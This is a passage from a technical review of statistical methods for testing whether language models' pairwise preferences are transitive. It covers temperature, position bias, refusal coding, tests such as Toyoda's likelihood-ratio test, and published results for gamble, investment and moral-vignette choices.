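Some services also withhold the probabilities. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude for this reason, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Access also changes between model versions. *MORABLES* (2025) listed Gemini Flash 2.0 among the models without usable probabilities, but Wasson and colleagues obtained probabilities for the top 20 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

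### Sampling and counting

Counting repeated answers works with any model that returns text. Chawla and colleagues asked each question repeatedly at the model's default temperature and recorded the choice that followed any reasoning. Song and colleagues also counted answers, but allowed only one token per answer because some of their models otherwise produced unusable text. They acknowledged that this might restrict reasoning, so their counts, like first-token probabilities, don't capture what a model would choose after writing out its reasoning.

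Choice probabilities estimated by counting answers have sampling error. An estimate of 0.7 from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.05. It takes more answers to tell which option the model chooses more often when the split is closer to even.

The usual error formula also assumes independent draws. Each question should start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. A fixed random seed can produce the same answer every time, so 100 answers would contain no more information than one. Reusing a list of seeds for different pairs is less harmful, but it can make the errors on those pairs correlated, and most tests of transitivity assume uncorrelated errors.

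Asking a model to state percentages is different from asking it to choose, so the stated percentages can't stand in for choice probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* compared the two methods by having a Llama model choose destinations for flights from one airport. The sampled choices were concentrated on very few destinations, while the percentages that the model wrote down were spread over many.

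### Why softmax does not imply the Bradley-Terry model

A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the labels "1" and "2" have logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of "1" after dividing by the sum is

e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with strengths e^z₁ and e^z₂. The resemblance does not by itself show that every language model is a Bradley-Terry chooser (also called a Luce chooser) or that its majorities can never form a cycle.

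The logits are for the options' labels, and the model computes them from the whole prompt, which contains both options. Replacing A with C as the alternative to B changes the prompt, so B need not have a score that carries over from one pair to the next. Let ℓ(A,B) be the logit difference in favor of A when the prompt offers A and B. Under softmax, ℓ(A,B) equals the log odds of choosing A over B. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 has log odds, so softmax does not restrict how the choice probabilities for different pairs relate to one another.

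The Bradley-Terry model does place one. For every three options, the differences must add up:

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) = ℓ(A,C)

If they do, we can recover the scores by giving one option, say C, a score of 0 and every other option X a score of ℓ(X,C). Then ℓ(A,B) is always A's score minus B's. This is the logarithmic form of the rule that odds multiply along a chain. The ordered case of the three applicants breaks the rule slightly and the cyclic case breaks it badly, but a softmax layer could produce either.

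Luce's rule holds among the tokens within a single prompt. The odds of "1" against "2" stay the same whichever other tokens we exclude, so dividing by the sum is valid. We need to test whether the rule also holds among the options across prompts.

### Temperature and one-token answers

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T, so ℓ(A,B) becomes ℓ(A,B)/T. For one-token answers, this change is increasing and symmetric, so it preserves the majority relation and weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity at every temperature above zero. At temperature zero, the system picks the label with the higher logit, so one answer per pair gives the majority relation, provided no other token is more likely than both labels.

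Close pairs need more care because answers can still vary at temperature 0. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had models pick the better of two news summaries at temperature 0, repeating identical requests. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its choices between runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 4%.

Other verdicts do depend on temperature. The table extends the earlier example of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to more temperatures. A mixture of orderings fits only if the left side of the triangle inequality is at most 1.

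| Temperature | p(A,B) and p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Left side | Mixture fits | Every pair at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.18 | 0.99999 | 0.905 | 1.10 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.20 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.534 | 0.82 | Yes | No |

Whether the choice probabilities fit a mixture of orderings changes at a temperature of about 1.75. Any one-token choice probabilities will fit such a mixture at a high enough temperature, because they all approach one half.

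Lowering the temperature, by contrast, can help a model pass Wasson and colleagues' certainty test, which requires it to make the same choice nine times in ten. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7 each time. It fails the test, and to pass, its odds must rise from 7/3 to 9, which happens at T = ln(7/3)/ln 9, or about 0.385. At 0.38 all three probabilities are just above 0.9, so the model looks decisive even though only the temperature has changed. Wasson and colleagues ran their commercial models at temperature 1 to get unscaled probabilities.

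At temperature 0, the transitivity tests all give the same result. Barring ties, every choice probability is 0 or 1, so a model passes every test if its choices form an ordering and fails every test if they form a cycle. Data collected at temperature 0 can show which option wins each pair, but not how strongly the model prefers it.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.9, a label with probability 0.92 becomes certain, while one with probability 0.88 stays at 0.88. The cut-off doesn't change which label wins, but it can erase violations of the moderate and strong conditions. Researchers who estimate probabilities by counting answers should set top-p to 1, which disables the cut-off.

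### Models that reason first

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice probability is an average over all the reasoning it might produce:

p(A,B) = Σ P(r) × p(A,B | r)

Here r is one possible piece of reasoning, P(r) is its probability, and p(A,B | r) is the probability of picking A after r. Temperature changes both P(r) and p(A,B | r), so the argument for one-token answers no longer applies.

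Changing the temperature can even change which option wins more often. Suppose the first word of the employer's model's reasoning determines which consideration it follows. With probability 0.4 it begins with test scores and then always picks B. It begins with experience or references with probability 0.3 each, and then always picks A. At temperature 1, A wins 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely opening, and below about 0.41 B wins more often than A. At temperature 0 the model always begins with test scores and so always picks B, even though B is the less common choice at temperature 1.

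The majority choice for each pair can switch at a different temperature, so a model's choices may form an ordering at one temperature and a cycle at another. The single answer at temperature 0 therefore doesn't reliably give the majority choice at the temperature users get.

Researchers often can't control the temperature. Zarei and colleagues found that two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11% to 15% of their choices between identical requests, several times the rate for the other two models. The service offers no temperature setting for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-OSS-120b still samples during its reasoning. With such models, the researcher has to estimate choice probabilities by repeating each request and counting the choices. If the model's weights are available, it would help to read the label probabilities at the end of each sampled piece of reasoning and average them.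 This removes the sampling error in the last step but still requires many samples.

### A collection protocol

The safest approach is to store every answer as its own record, with the exact prompt, the order of the options, the labels, the raw reply and the settings, because researchers can't recover these details from totals.

The prompt should stay fixed, because small changes can shift choices unexpectedly. Zarei and colleagues let models answer "Equal" in one version of their prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came before the summaries, yet the share of choices that went to the first-listed summary rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. A researcher who tries several wordings should treat the choices from each as a separate data set. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings and repeated their transitivity tests within each wording and order.

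Answer labels need to be randomized. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that labels such as A and B are a main cause of models' preference for certain answer positions. Chawla and colleagues used random letters, but their published procedure draws them only once for each pair of items, so a model's preference for one letter would bias all the answers for that pair. Drawing new letters for every question would let that bias cancel out. Random labels average over many slightly different prompts, which is another reason to record the labels used.

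In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities were strongly correlated across different option labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. This suggests that the overall ranking doesn't depend much on the labels. But the winner could still change in close pairs, which are the most likely to decide whether a cycle exists.

Studies also need to record refusals, because researchers count them differently. Chawla and colleagues discard replies that contain no valid choice, while *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each refusal as half a vote for each option. Suppose a model picks A 9 times, picks B once and refuses 90 times. Discarding the refusals gives p(A,B) = 0.9, and splitting them gives 0.54. A wins either way, but only 0.9 passes the certainty test. Splitting refusals can also break the moderate condition when the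 model refuses some comparisons more often than others. Suppose that, when it answers, a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.7 each, and A over C with probability 0.8. These probabilities satisfy the condition. If the model refuses 80% of the questions comparing A with C but none of the others, splitting the refusals lowers p(A,C) to 0.56, and the condition fails.

The settings to report include the model version, temperature, top-p, any length limit and reasoning effort. When Zarei and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of "Equal" answers fell from 12.7% to 2.3%, though they ran each setting only once. For every run, they also recorded the model version that the service reported. Without that record, a model update during data collection could be mistaken for inconsistent preferences.

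### Why the two orders need separate records

If a model always picks the first option and the employer lists applicants alphabetically, the model picks A over B, B over C and A over C every time. This ordering is perfectly consistent and passes even the certainty test. If the employer reverses the lists, the model produces the opposite ordering, which is equally consistent. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for every pair, so the model looks indifferent between all the applicants. These averages satisfy every transitivity condition and fit a Bradley-Terry model with equal strengths.

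| Model | p(A,B) with A first | p(A,B) with B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prefers A but leans to the first option | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Prefers A whatever the order | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. In the third row, the majority winner depends on the order.

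Real models can come close to the first row. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 27 runs in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same thing. The models picked the same position both times on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

No fixed correction will remove this bias, because its direction depends on the prompt. When the news article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was listed first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs, and whichever was listed second on 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first-listed summary in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second-listed on 26%. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that the same model leaned towards the second-listed statement by nearly four percentage points in one study and showed almost no lean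 in another.

Mazeika and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and many other researchers nevertheless combine the two orders, with good reason. Suppose a model chooses by position in a fraction q of cases, and otherwise picks A with probability c. Averaging over the two orders gives A a probability of (1 − q)c + q/2, which is on the same side of one half as c unless q is 1. The average therefore recovers the option that the model would pick more often on content alone.

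The strength of the preference is harder to recover, because q can vary from pair to pair. Żatuchin found that Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of items when judging its own product descriptions, but on 26% when judging other models'. Averaging the two orders then pulls some pairs much closer to one half than others, which can change whether the choices appear to satisfy the moderate and strong conditions. If position interacts with content in a more complicated way, even which option wins on average may be misleading. For example, Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and items and got orderings that matched none of the separate data sets. Each order should therefore be tested for transitivity separately before the two are combined.

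## Testing whether a majority ordering exists

Suppose the employer has asked two models about each pair of applicants 100 times, always with the same prompt and listing order. The first model picked A over B 62 times, B over C 58 times and A over C 66 times. The second picked A over B 55 times, B over C 54 times and A over C 62 times. Both models' majorities give the ordering A, B, C. But these shares only estimate the choice probabilities, so the true majorities could still form a cycle, which is more plausible for the second model than for the first.

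### Why counting cycles misleads

Many studies of human choice ask about each pair once and count the triples in which the answers form a cycle. Fair coin flips make one triple in four cyclic, so the count is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Some researchers call choices intransitive only if they fail to form an ordering more often than coin flips would. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, object that someone who flipped coins would then count as transitive. This benchmark also becomes useless with more options. Seven options have 2,097,152 possible patterns of winners, of which only 5,040 are orderings. Coin flips therefore fail to produce an ordering 99.8% of the time, and no chooser can fail much more often than that.

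The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far the choices are from an ordering. Suppose five applicants are ranked from A to E, and only one result contradicts the ranking. If E beats A, three triples are cyclic, but if C beats A, only one is. Reversing that one result restores the ordering in both cases.

Counting cycles among majorities has a similar problem. If a model is indifferent between three options, each majority is a coin flip, so the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, no matter how many answers the analyst collects.

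These problems affected the conclusions of a brain-imaging study that scored 30 people on an "index of intransitivity" and classified 18 of them as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the data and found that a model allowing intransitivity best described the choices of only seven people. The choices of one person who barely reached the index's cut-off gave very strong evidence against transitivity, while those of another with a much higher score fitted a random-preference model well.

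### Weak transitivity as the null hypothesis

A proper test has to allow for sampling error on all the pairs together. Five options make ten pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Stricter thresholds for each pair prevent this but make real violations harder to detect.

Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, developed a joint test in which weak stochastic transitivity is the null hypothesis, the assumption kept unless the data count strongly against it. The test compares two likelihoods, which are probabilities of the observed answers under a model. The first uses the best-fitting unconstrained choice probabilities, which are the observed shares. The second uses the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of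 the first likelihood to the second.

If the observed majorities already form an ordering, the two likelihoods are equal and the statistic is zero. If three options form a cycle, the best fit consistent with an ordering sets the weakest majority to one half. The statistic then measures how poorly an even split fits the choices between that pair.

Because the repaired probability lies on the boundary of what the condition allows, the usual chi-square critical values are wrong. When the true probability is exactly one half, the observed share falls on the permitted side about half the time, and the statistic is then zero. The correct reference distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, called chi-bar-square. Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one of Tversky's violations remained statistically significant when Iverson and Falmagne used the correct distribution.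 Regenwetter and colleagues also found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over a 20-year period, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

This kind of test can provide evidence of a cycle, but passing it is not evidence of an ordering. Both of the employer's models pass perfectly because their observed majorities are transitive, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The test can also easily miss real cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.55 each. With 100 answers per pair, the test finds a significant violation only if all three majorities reach at least 59 answers, which happens less than 2% of the time.

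### Bayes factors and the size of the model

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for a condition as well as against it. Here it is the average probability of the data under a model that allows only choice probabilities satisfying the condition, divided by the average under a model that allows any choice probabilities. Song and colleagues treat a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence for the unconstrained model, and anything in between as inconclusive. These thresholds, the square root of 10 and its reciprocal, follow a convention of the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

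A simple way to calculate the Bayes factor starts by drawing many sets of choice probabilities at random, without using the data, and recording the share that satisfies the condition. The next step is to do the same with draws from the posterior, which is the distribution of plausible probabilities given the data. The Bayes factor is the second share divided by the first. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Heck and Davis-Stober, 2018) describes efficient ways to do this and provides software.

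The second share can't exceed 1, so the largest possible Bayes factor is one divided by the share of the probability space that the model allows. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the limits for the weak condition are:

| Options | Share of the space allowed | Largest Bayes factor | Posterior share needed to reach 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.33 | Impossible |
| 4 | 37.5% | 2.67 | Impossible |
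| 5 | 11.7% | 8.53 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.24% | 416 | 0.8% |

With three or four options, no amount of data can produce substantial evidence for the weak condition by this standard. The employer's two models have Bayes factors of about 1.33 and 1.28, which are inconclusive and nearly equal.

The last column shows a more serious problem. With five options, a Bayes factor can pass 3.16 when only 37% of the posterior satisfies the weak condition, because 11.7% of the prior did. With seven options, a posterior share of less than 1% is enough. The Bayes factor measures how much the data have strengthened the case for an ordering, not how probable an ordering now is. A researcher who considered the two models equally likely beforehand would still favor the constrained model by about three to one, but that prior already favors orderings heavily. It is therefore best to report the posterior share alongside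 the Bayes factor.

The limits also complicate comparisons between models. In Brown and colleagues' reanalysis of choices among five lotteries, four people had the maximum Bayes factor for weak transitivity, 8.53. One of the four also had a Bayes factor of 13.65 for the random-preference model, so they assigned that person to random preference. But random preference allows only about 5% of the probability space for five options, so its maximum is about 20. That person's choices fitted weak transitivity as well as any choices could, and weak transitivity had the lower Bayes factor only because it allows more of the probability space.

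### Toyoda's test for affirming an ordering

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, tests the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, which is the reverse of the usual one. Rejecting it is therefore positive evidence that an ordering exists, possibly with ties.

The calculation begins by measuring how far each pair is from an even split. If a model picks one option in a share x of n answers, the distance is

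D(x) = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

This is zero when x is one half and increases as the split becomes more lopsided. It is how much likelihood we lose by assuming that the true probability is one half.

Now take three options whose observed majorities form the ordering A, B, C. There are two ways to turn them into a cycle. One is to reverse the result between A and C. The other is to reverse both of the other results, so that B beats A and C beats B while A still beats C. The score for the triple is the price of the cheaper way:

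T = the smaller of D(A,C) and D(A,B) + D(B,C)

A triple that already forms a cycle scores zero. With more than three options, the test statistic is the lowest score of any triple. For the employer's two models, the figures are:

| | First model: share | First model: D | Second model: share | Second model: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | 5.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.58 | 2.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
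| A over C | 0.66 | 10.42 | 0.62 | 5.82 |
| A over B and B over C together | | 8.39 | | 1.64 |
| **T** | | **8.39** | | **1.64** |

The critical value is about 4.23 at the 5% level and 7.29 at the 1% level. The first model's result, about 8.4, is high enough to affirm an ordering even at the 1% level. The second model's result, about 1.6, is too low at either level, although its observed majorities form the same ordering. This doesn't show that the second model has a cycle. With the same shares, about 260 answers per pair would be enough to affirm an ordering.

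The critical value comes from the case in which a false alarm is most likely. Suppose a model always picks C over A, but splits evenly between A and B and between B and C. Weak transitivity fails, because the two ties would require the model to pick A over C at least half the time. But by luck, the samples may lean towards C over B and B over A, which looks like the ordering C, B, A. Both samples lean this way a quarter of the time, and exactly one does half the time. In large samples, the false-alarm rate for a critical value c is therefore

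½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. Setting this to 0.05 gives 4.23.

The same critical value works for 3 options and for 15, which contain 455 triples, because the analyst can affirm an ordering only if every triple scores above it. If weak transitivity fails, at least one triple violates it, and that triple passes no more often than it would in a three-option test. More comparisons usually mean more false alarms, but here additional triples can only make a false alarm less likely. The maximum false-alarm rate, called the size of the test, is the same for any number of options. Toyoda shows this by adding options that always lose to the original three, which leaves the result unchanged.

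More options make it harder to affirm a real ordering. Any two options that are not neighbours in the ordering must pass the test on their own, which requires the higher-ranked option to win at least 61 choices out of 100. Neighbours can be closer, or even tie, as long as no two ties are consecutive. If A and B split evenly and each beats C 75 times out of 100, the statistic is about 26. The analyst can then be confident that an ordering exists without knowing whether A or B should come first.

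In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 options and 100 to 900 answers per pair, Toyoda found false-alarm rates close to 5% in the worst case. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues had a rate well above 5% in the same case, and the rate rose with more data. That test assumes that every probability differs from one half by at least a margin chosen in advance, which is not true in the worst case. When Toyoda simulated a clearer violation, with one probability of 0.4 and the rest at 0.6, neither test gave a false alarm in 2,000 runs.

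Haddenhorst's test was generally better at detecting real orderings when every probability was 0.55. At 0.65, Toyoda's test needed fewer answers, especially with 15 options. Toyoda's test needs a great many answers when preferences are weak. With 15 options, 91 pairs are not neighbours in the ordering. If every probability is 0.55, each of these pairs passes only about five times in six even with 900 answers, so the test almost never affirms the ordering. A failure to affirm an ordering is therefore expected when the list is long and the options are similar.

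The test assumes independent answers and the same number of answers for every pair. Toyoda leaves incomplete and unbalanced data to future work, so the test doesn't yet suit studies that save money by sampling only some pairs.

### The linear programme for random preference

The tests so far mostly concern a single ordering. To find out whether a mixture of orderings could produce the choice probabilities, the analyst can look for the mixture directly. This means listing every possible ordering and giving each an unknown weight, subject to these conditions:

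- No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.
- For every pair, the weights of the orderings that rank A above B add up to p(A,B).

A linear programme, a standard computer calculation, either finds such weights or proves that none exist. For the invented cyclic case of three applicants, it could return the earlier mixture of 30%, 30% and 40%. Wasson and colleagues ran the calculation for seven moral principles, with 5,040 weights and 21 pairs.

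With up to five options, the triangle inequalities give the same answer as the linear programme with less work. With six or more, they are not enough, because each inequality involves only three options and some conflicts involve more. The probabilities in the earlier six-option example satisfy every triangle inequality, yet the linear programme would find no mixture.

A complete list of inequalities exists for larger sets but soon becomes unmanageable. Regenwetter and colleagues' 2010 article gives 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. The number of orderings grows much more slowly, from 720 to 5,040 to 40,320. Heck and Davis-Stober explain that the inequalities describe the sides of a region of permitted probabilities, while the orderings are its corners. Converting between the two descriptions can be infeasible, but the linear programme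 needs only the corners. The programme still becomes difficult at ten options, which have more than 3.6 million orderings.

The programme's answer is exact for the probabilities that the analyst enters. If these are shares from repeated sampling, a model that follows a mixture may fall just outside the region because of sampling error. The analyst must then find the best-fitting mixture and test whether the observed shares differ from it by more than chance would explain, using either a Bayes factor or a chi-bar-square distribution that depends on the shape of the region nearby. Both of the employer's models fit a mixture perfectly, but so would a model that made every choice by tossing a fair coin.

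Pooling can change the results of both kinds of test. Averaging sets of probabilities that each fit a mixture always gives another set that fits, since the analyst can average the mixtures too. But averaging sets that each satisfy the weak condition can give a set that violates it. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one data set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first has the ordering A, B, C and the second has B, C, A. Their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

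### Exact probabilities and near-ties

When the analyst reads the probabilities from the first token, there is no sampling error, so the tests need no critical value. The analyst can test the weak condition by checking every triple, and the linear programme gives a definite answer, within a small rounding tolerance.

Even an exact probability of 0.501 is nearly a tie, and a small change to the prompt could move it to 0.499. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of data sets that differed only in which option came first. In eight pairs, only one of the two orders satisfied the weak condition. In five pairs, only one satisfied the random-preference model.

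A useful precaution is to calculate how far the probabilities would have to move before the majority choices formed a cycle. For three options ordered A, B, C, define the lead of one option over another as the amount by which its probability of being chosen exceeds one half. The margin is either A's lead over C or the larger of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, whichever is smaller. If the employer's shares were exact probabilities, the margin would be 0.12 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. A change of wording that moved every probability by less than 0.12 would leave the first model with an ordering, though B and C might change places.

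The analyst can compare this margin with how much the probabilities move when the options swap places or the question's wording changes slightly. If they move by 0.1, the second model's ordering may hold only for the original prompt. Collecting more answers to that prompt would not help, because the uncertainty is about wording. To claim that an ordering holds for the question in general, the analyst needs to test a range of reasonable wordings and report how many produce it.

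## Which language models have passed the tests

Language models usually pass tests of transitivity when they choose between gambles or investments. They fail more often when they judge which of two wrongs is worse, and no model has yet produced an ordering in every set of moral choices that researchers gave it. The tests also varied greatly in strictness, so the subject matter may explain only part of the difference.

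### Gambles and investments

In February 2025 Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all of them now old. Five were base models, which continue a text, and five were chat or instruct models, which were trained further to follow requests. The models chose between gambles from five sets, each containing five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky's experiments. In one set, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24.

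Song and colleagues wrote every question in six formats, giving the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize with a dollar sign, the word "dollars" or neither. They asked each question in both orders with ten random seeds. This made 60,000 choices in all, or 20 per pair for each model and format. (Their published list contains one seed twice, so two of the ten runs may be copies.)

Of the 600 Bayes factors calculated, half were for the weak condition and half for random preference. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against random preference and one against the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from a single format, which used percentages and dollar signs, although the format did not change the gambles' value.

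Song and colleagues suggest that the further training made answers more variable. It could also have made them less variable, because a model that chooses more decisively can break the triangle inequality without changing any of its majority choices.

The base models failed none of the tests, but this is weak evidence that they have orderly preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders in which each pair of gambles was listed, so a model that always picked the first gamble would look evenly split on every pair. Its Bayes factor would be about 1 for the weak condition, which is inconclusive, and close to the maximum of 20 for random preference, because even splits are well within what a mixture of orderings allows. Song and colleagues found that the base models' choices consistently supported random preference, but indecision would produce the same result.

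A revised version of the study is in press at *Computational Brain & Behavior*. Wasson and colleagues took the method of reading first-token probabilities and the test at the 0.9 threshold from this study.

Results for investment choices are similar. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, with one-token answers and no reasoning. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, they counted how often it also preferred A to C. Coin flips would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.7% and every other model at least 95.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 100%.

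These scores come from averages over the two presentation orders, and position strongly affected the choices. When both portfolios were identical, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same label almost every time. Buchanan and Foster averaged log odds rather than probabilities, which cancels a position bias exactly if it adds the same amount to the log odds of every pair. They tested separate groups of three portfolios, so a perfect score doesn't establish a single ordering of all the portfolios.

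### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues gave five models a harder task between January and April 2026. The models had to say which of two one-sentence vignettes was morally worse. Each vignette described a violation of one moral principle: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. For example, one pair compared a boy setting traps to kill stray cats with a US ambassador in Britain joking about the stupidity of Americans.

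There were six blocks of seven vignettes, running from the most to the least severe according to human raters. Each block gave 21 pairs, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders made 60 sets of choice probabilities, with 12 for each model:

| Model | Weak condition | Every choice at least 0.9 | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
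| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six passes would almost never occur by chance, because deciding each pair by coin flip produces a consistent ordering of seven options only once in about 400 attempts. But only GPT-5.2 was often decisive. DeepSeek had a majority ordering in nine sets, but in each set it followed that ordering less than 90% of the time on at least one pair.

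Of the 36 sets with a majority ordering, 13 also fitted random preference, and no mixture of orderings can reproduce the choices in the other 23. The remaining 24 sets failed both tests. Switching between sensible rankings could produce the walking adviser's cycle, but it could not produce the choices in any of these 24 sets.

However, 15 of the 24 failures were narrow, with only one of the 35 triples forming a cycle. When only one triple is cyclic, its three options must be adjacent, with all the others in order above and below them. Reversing any one of the three choices within the triple would restore a complete ranking.

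Across all 60 sets, 39 of 2,100 triples formed cycles, or just under 2%. If we label the options in each triple arbitrarily, this corresponds to about 95% on Buchanan and Foster's measure, not far below most of their results for investments. A good part of the apparent gap between moral and financial choices therefore comes from requiring all 35 triples in a set to be transitive.

In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had one cyclic triple, involving the same three vignettes for both models in both presentation orders. In these vignettes, a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. The repetition makes this cycle harder to dismiss than the others and suggests that something about comparing these vignettes causes it.

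### Why so few sets fitted random preference

Forty-seven of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets failed the random-preference test, but Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a violation in only 10 of 300 cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are less consistent, because 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.998 from certainty, while first-token probabilities are precise enough to do so.

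That precision makes the test very strict for decisive models. If a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.9999 each, it fits a mixture of orderings only if it picks A over C with probability at least 0.9998. A model that picks A over C with probability 0.998 fails, although no user would notice the difference. In one set, Llama 4 favored one option in every pair with probability at least 0.9 and still didn't fit a mixture.

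The count of 13 also depends on the linear programme's tolerance, which is the largest miss it still counts as a pass. Wasson and colleagues' description of the method has an unfilled symbol where the tolerance's value should be. They published the choice probabilities, so other researchers can check how many of the 47 failures were large enough to matter.

### Reversing the presentation order

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Of the four stable results, two were cycles that appeared in both orders, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek. The other two came from GPT-5.2's third and fourth blocks, the only blocks that produced the same complete ranking in both orders.

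The 26 changes range from a swap of two neighbours to an almost complete reversal. In 14 of the 30 comparisons, both orders produced a ranking, so we can count how many of the 21 pairwise winners changed:

| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Winners that changed in each block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20, 18 |
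| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave nearly the same ranking in both orders, while the other three models almost reversed theirs. Every set counted in this table still passed the weak test, so passing is little evidence that a model responds to the content of the vignettes.

A simple position bias doesn't explain these reversals well. A model that favored the first vignette would rank the vignettes in the order they were listed, whatever their content. But in the original order, Gemini's ranking for the fifth block was identical to GPT-5.2's, and Grok's for the fourth differed from GPT-5.2's by one swap. These models seem to have responded to the content in one order, then made the opposite choice on almost every pair in the other.

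In some of the reversed runs, the answers "1" and "2" may have been matched to the wrong vignettes. This mistake would turn a ranking upside down without changing whether the set passed any of the three tests. Correcting it would leave the count of 26 about the same but shrink the large reversals in the table to between one and four pairs. The raw probabilities that Wasson and colleagues released should be enough to check whether this happened.

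### How pooling produced a shared moral ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 choice probabilities each model gave for each pair of principles. With these averages, every model except Llama 4 satisfied both the weak condition and random preference. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that four models from different companies share a moral hierarchy.

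The separate sets don't support that conclusion. Gemini's averages fit a mixture of orderings, but none of its 12 sets does. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matches none of the rankings from the model's own sets. (Wasson and colleagues write that this is also true of GPT-5.2, but their list shows its pooled ranking in the fourth block in both orders.) But an exact match is a strict test when there are 5,040 possible rankings, and DeepSeek's and Grok's pooled rankings are each only one swap away from a ranking the model produced.

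If two sets of choice probabilities each fit random preference, pooling them gives a set that also fits, because the sets that fit form a convex region, one that contains the average of any two of its points. But pooling can also produce a fit from two sets that don't fit. Suppose that p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one presentation order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other. Each set violates a triangle inequality, but all three averages are 0.5, which fits easily.

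Weak transitivity is different because its region is not convex. Each ordering has its own part of the region, and a point halfway between points in two parts may belong to neither part. Pooling can therefore destroy a majority ordering as well as create one, as in the earlier example of two sets that each had a majority ordering but whose averages formed a cycle. Llama 4's averages contain 11 cyclic triples, although none of its separate sets has more than five.

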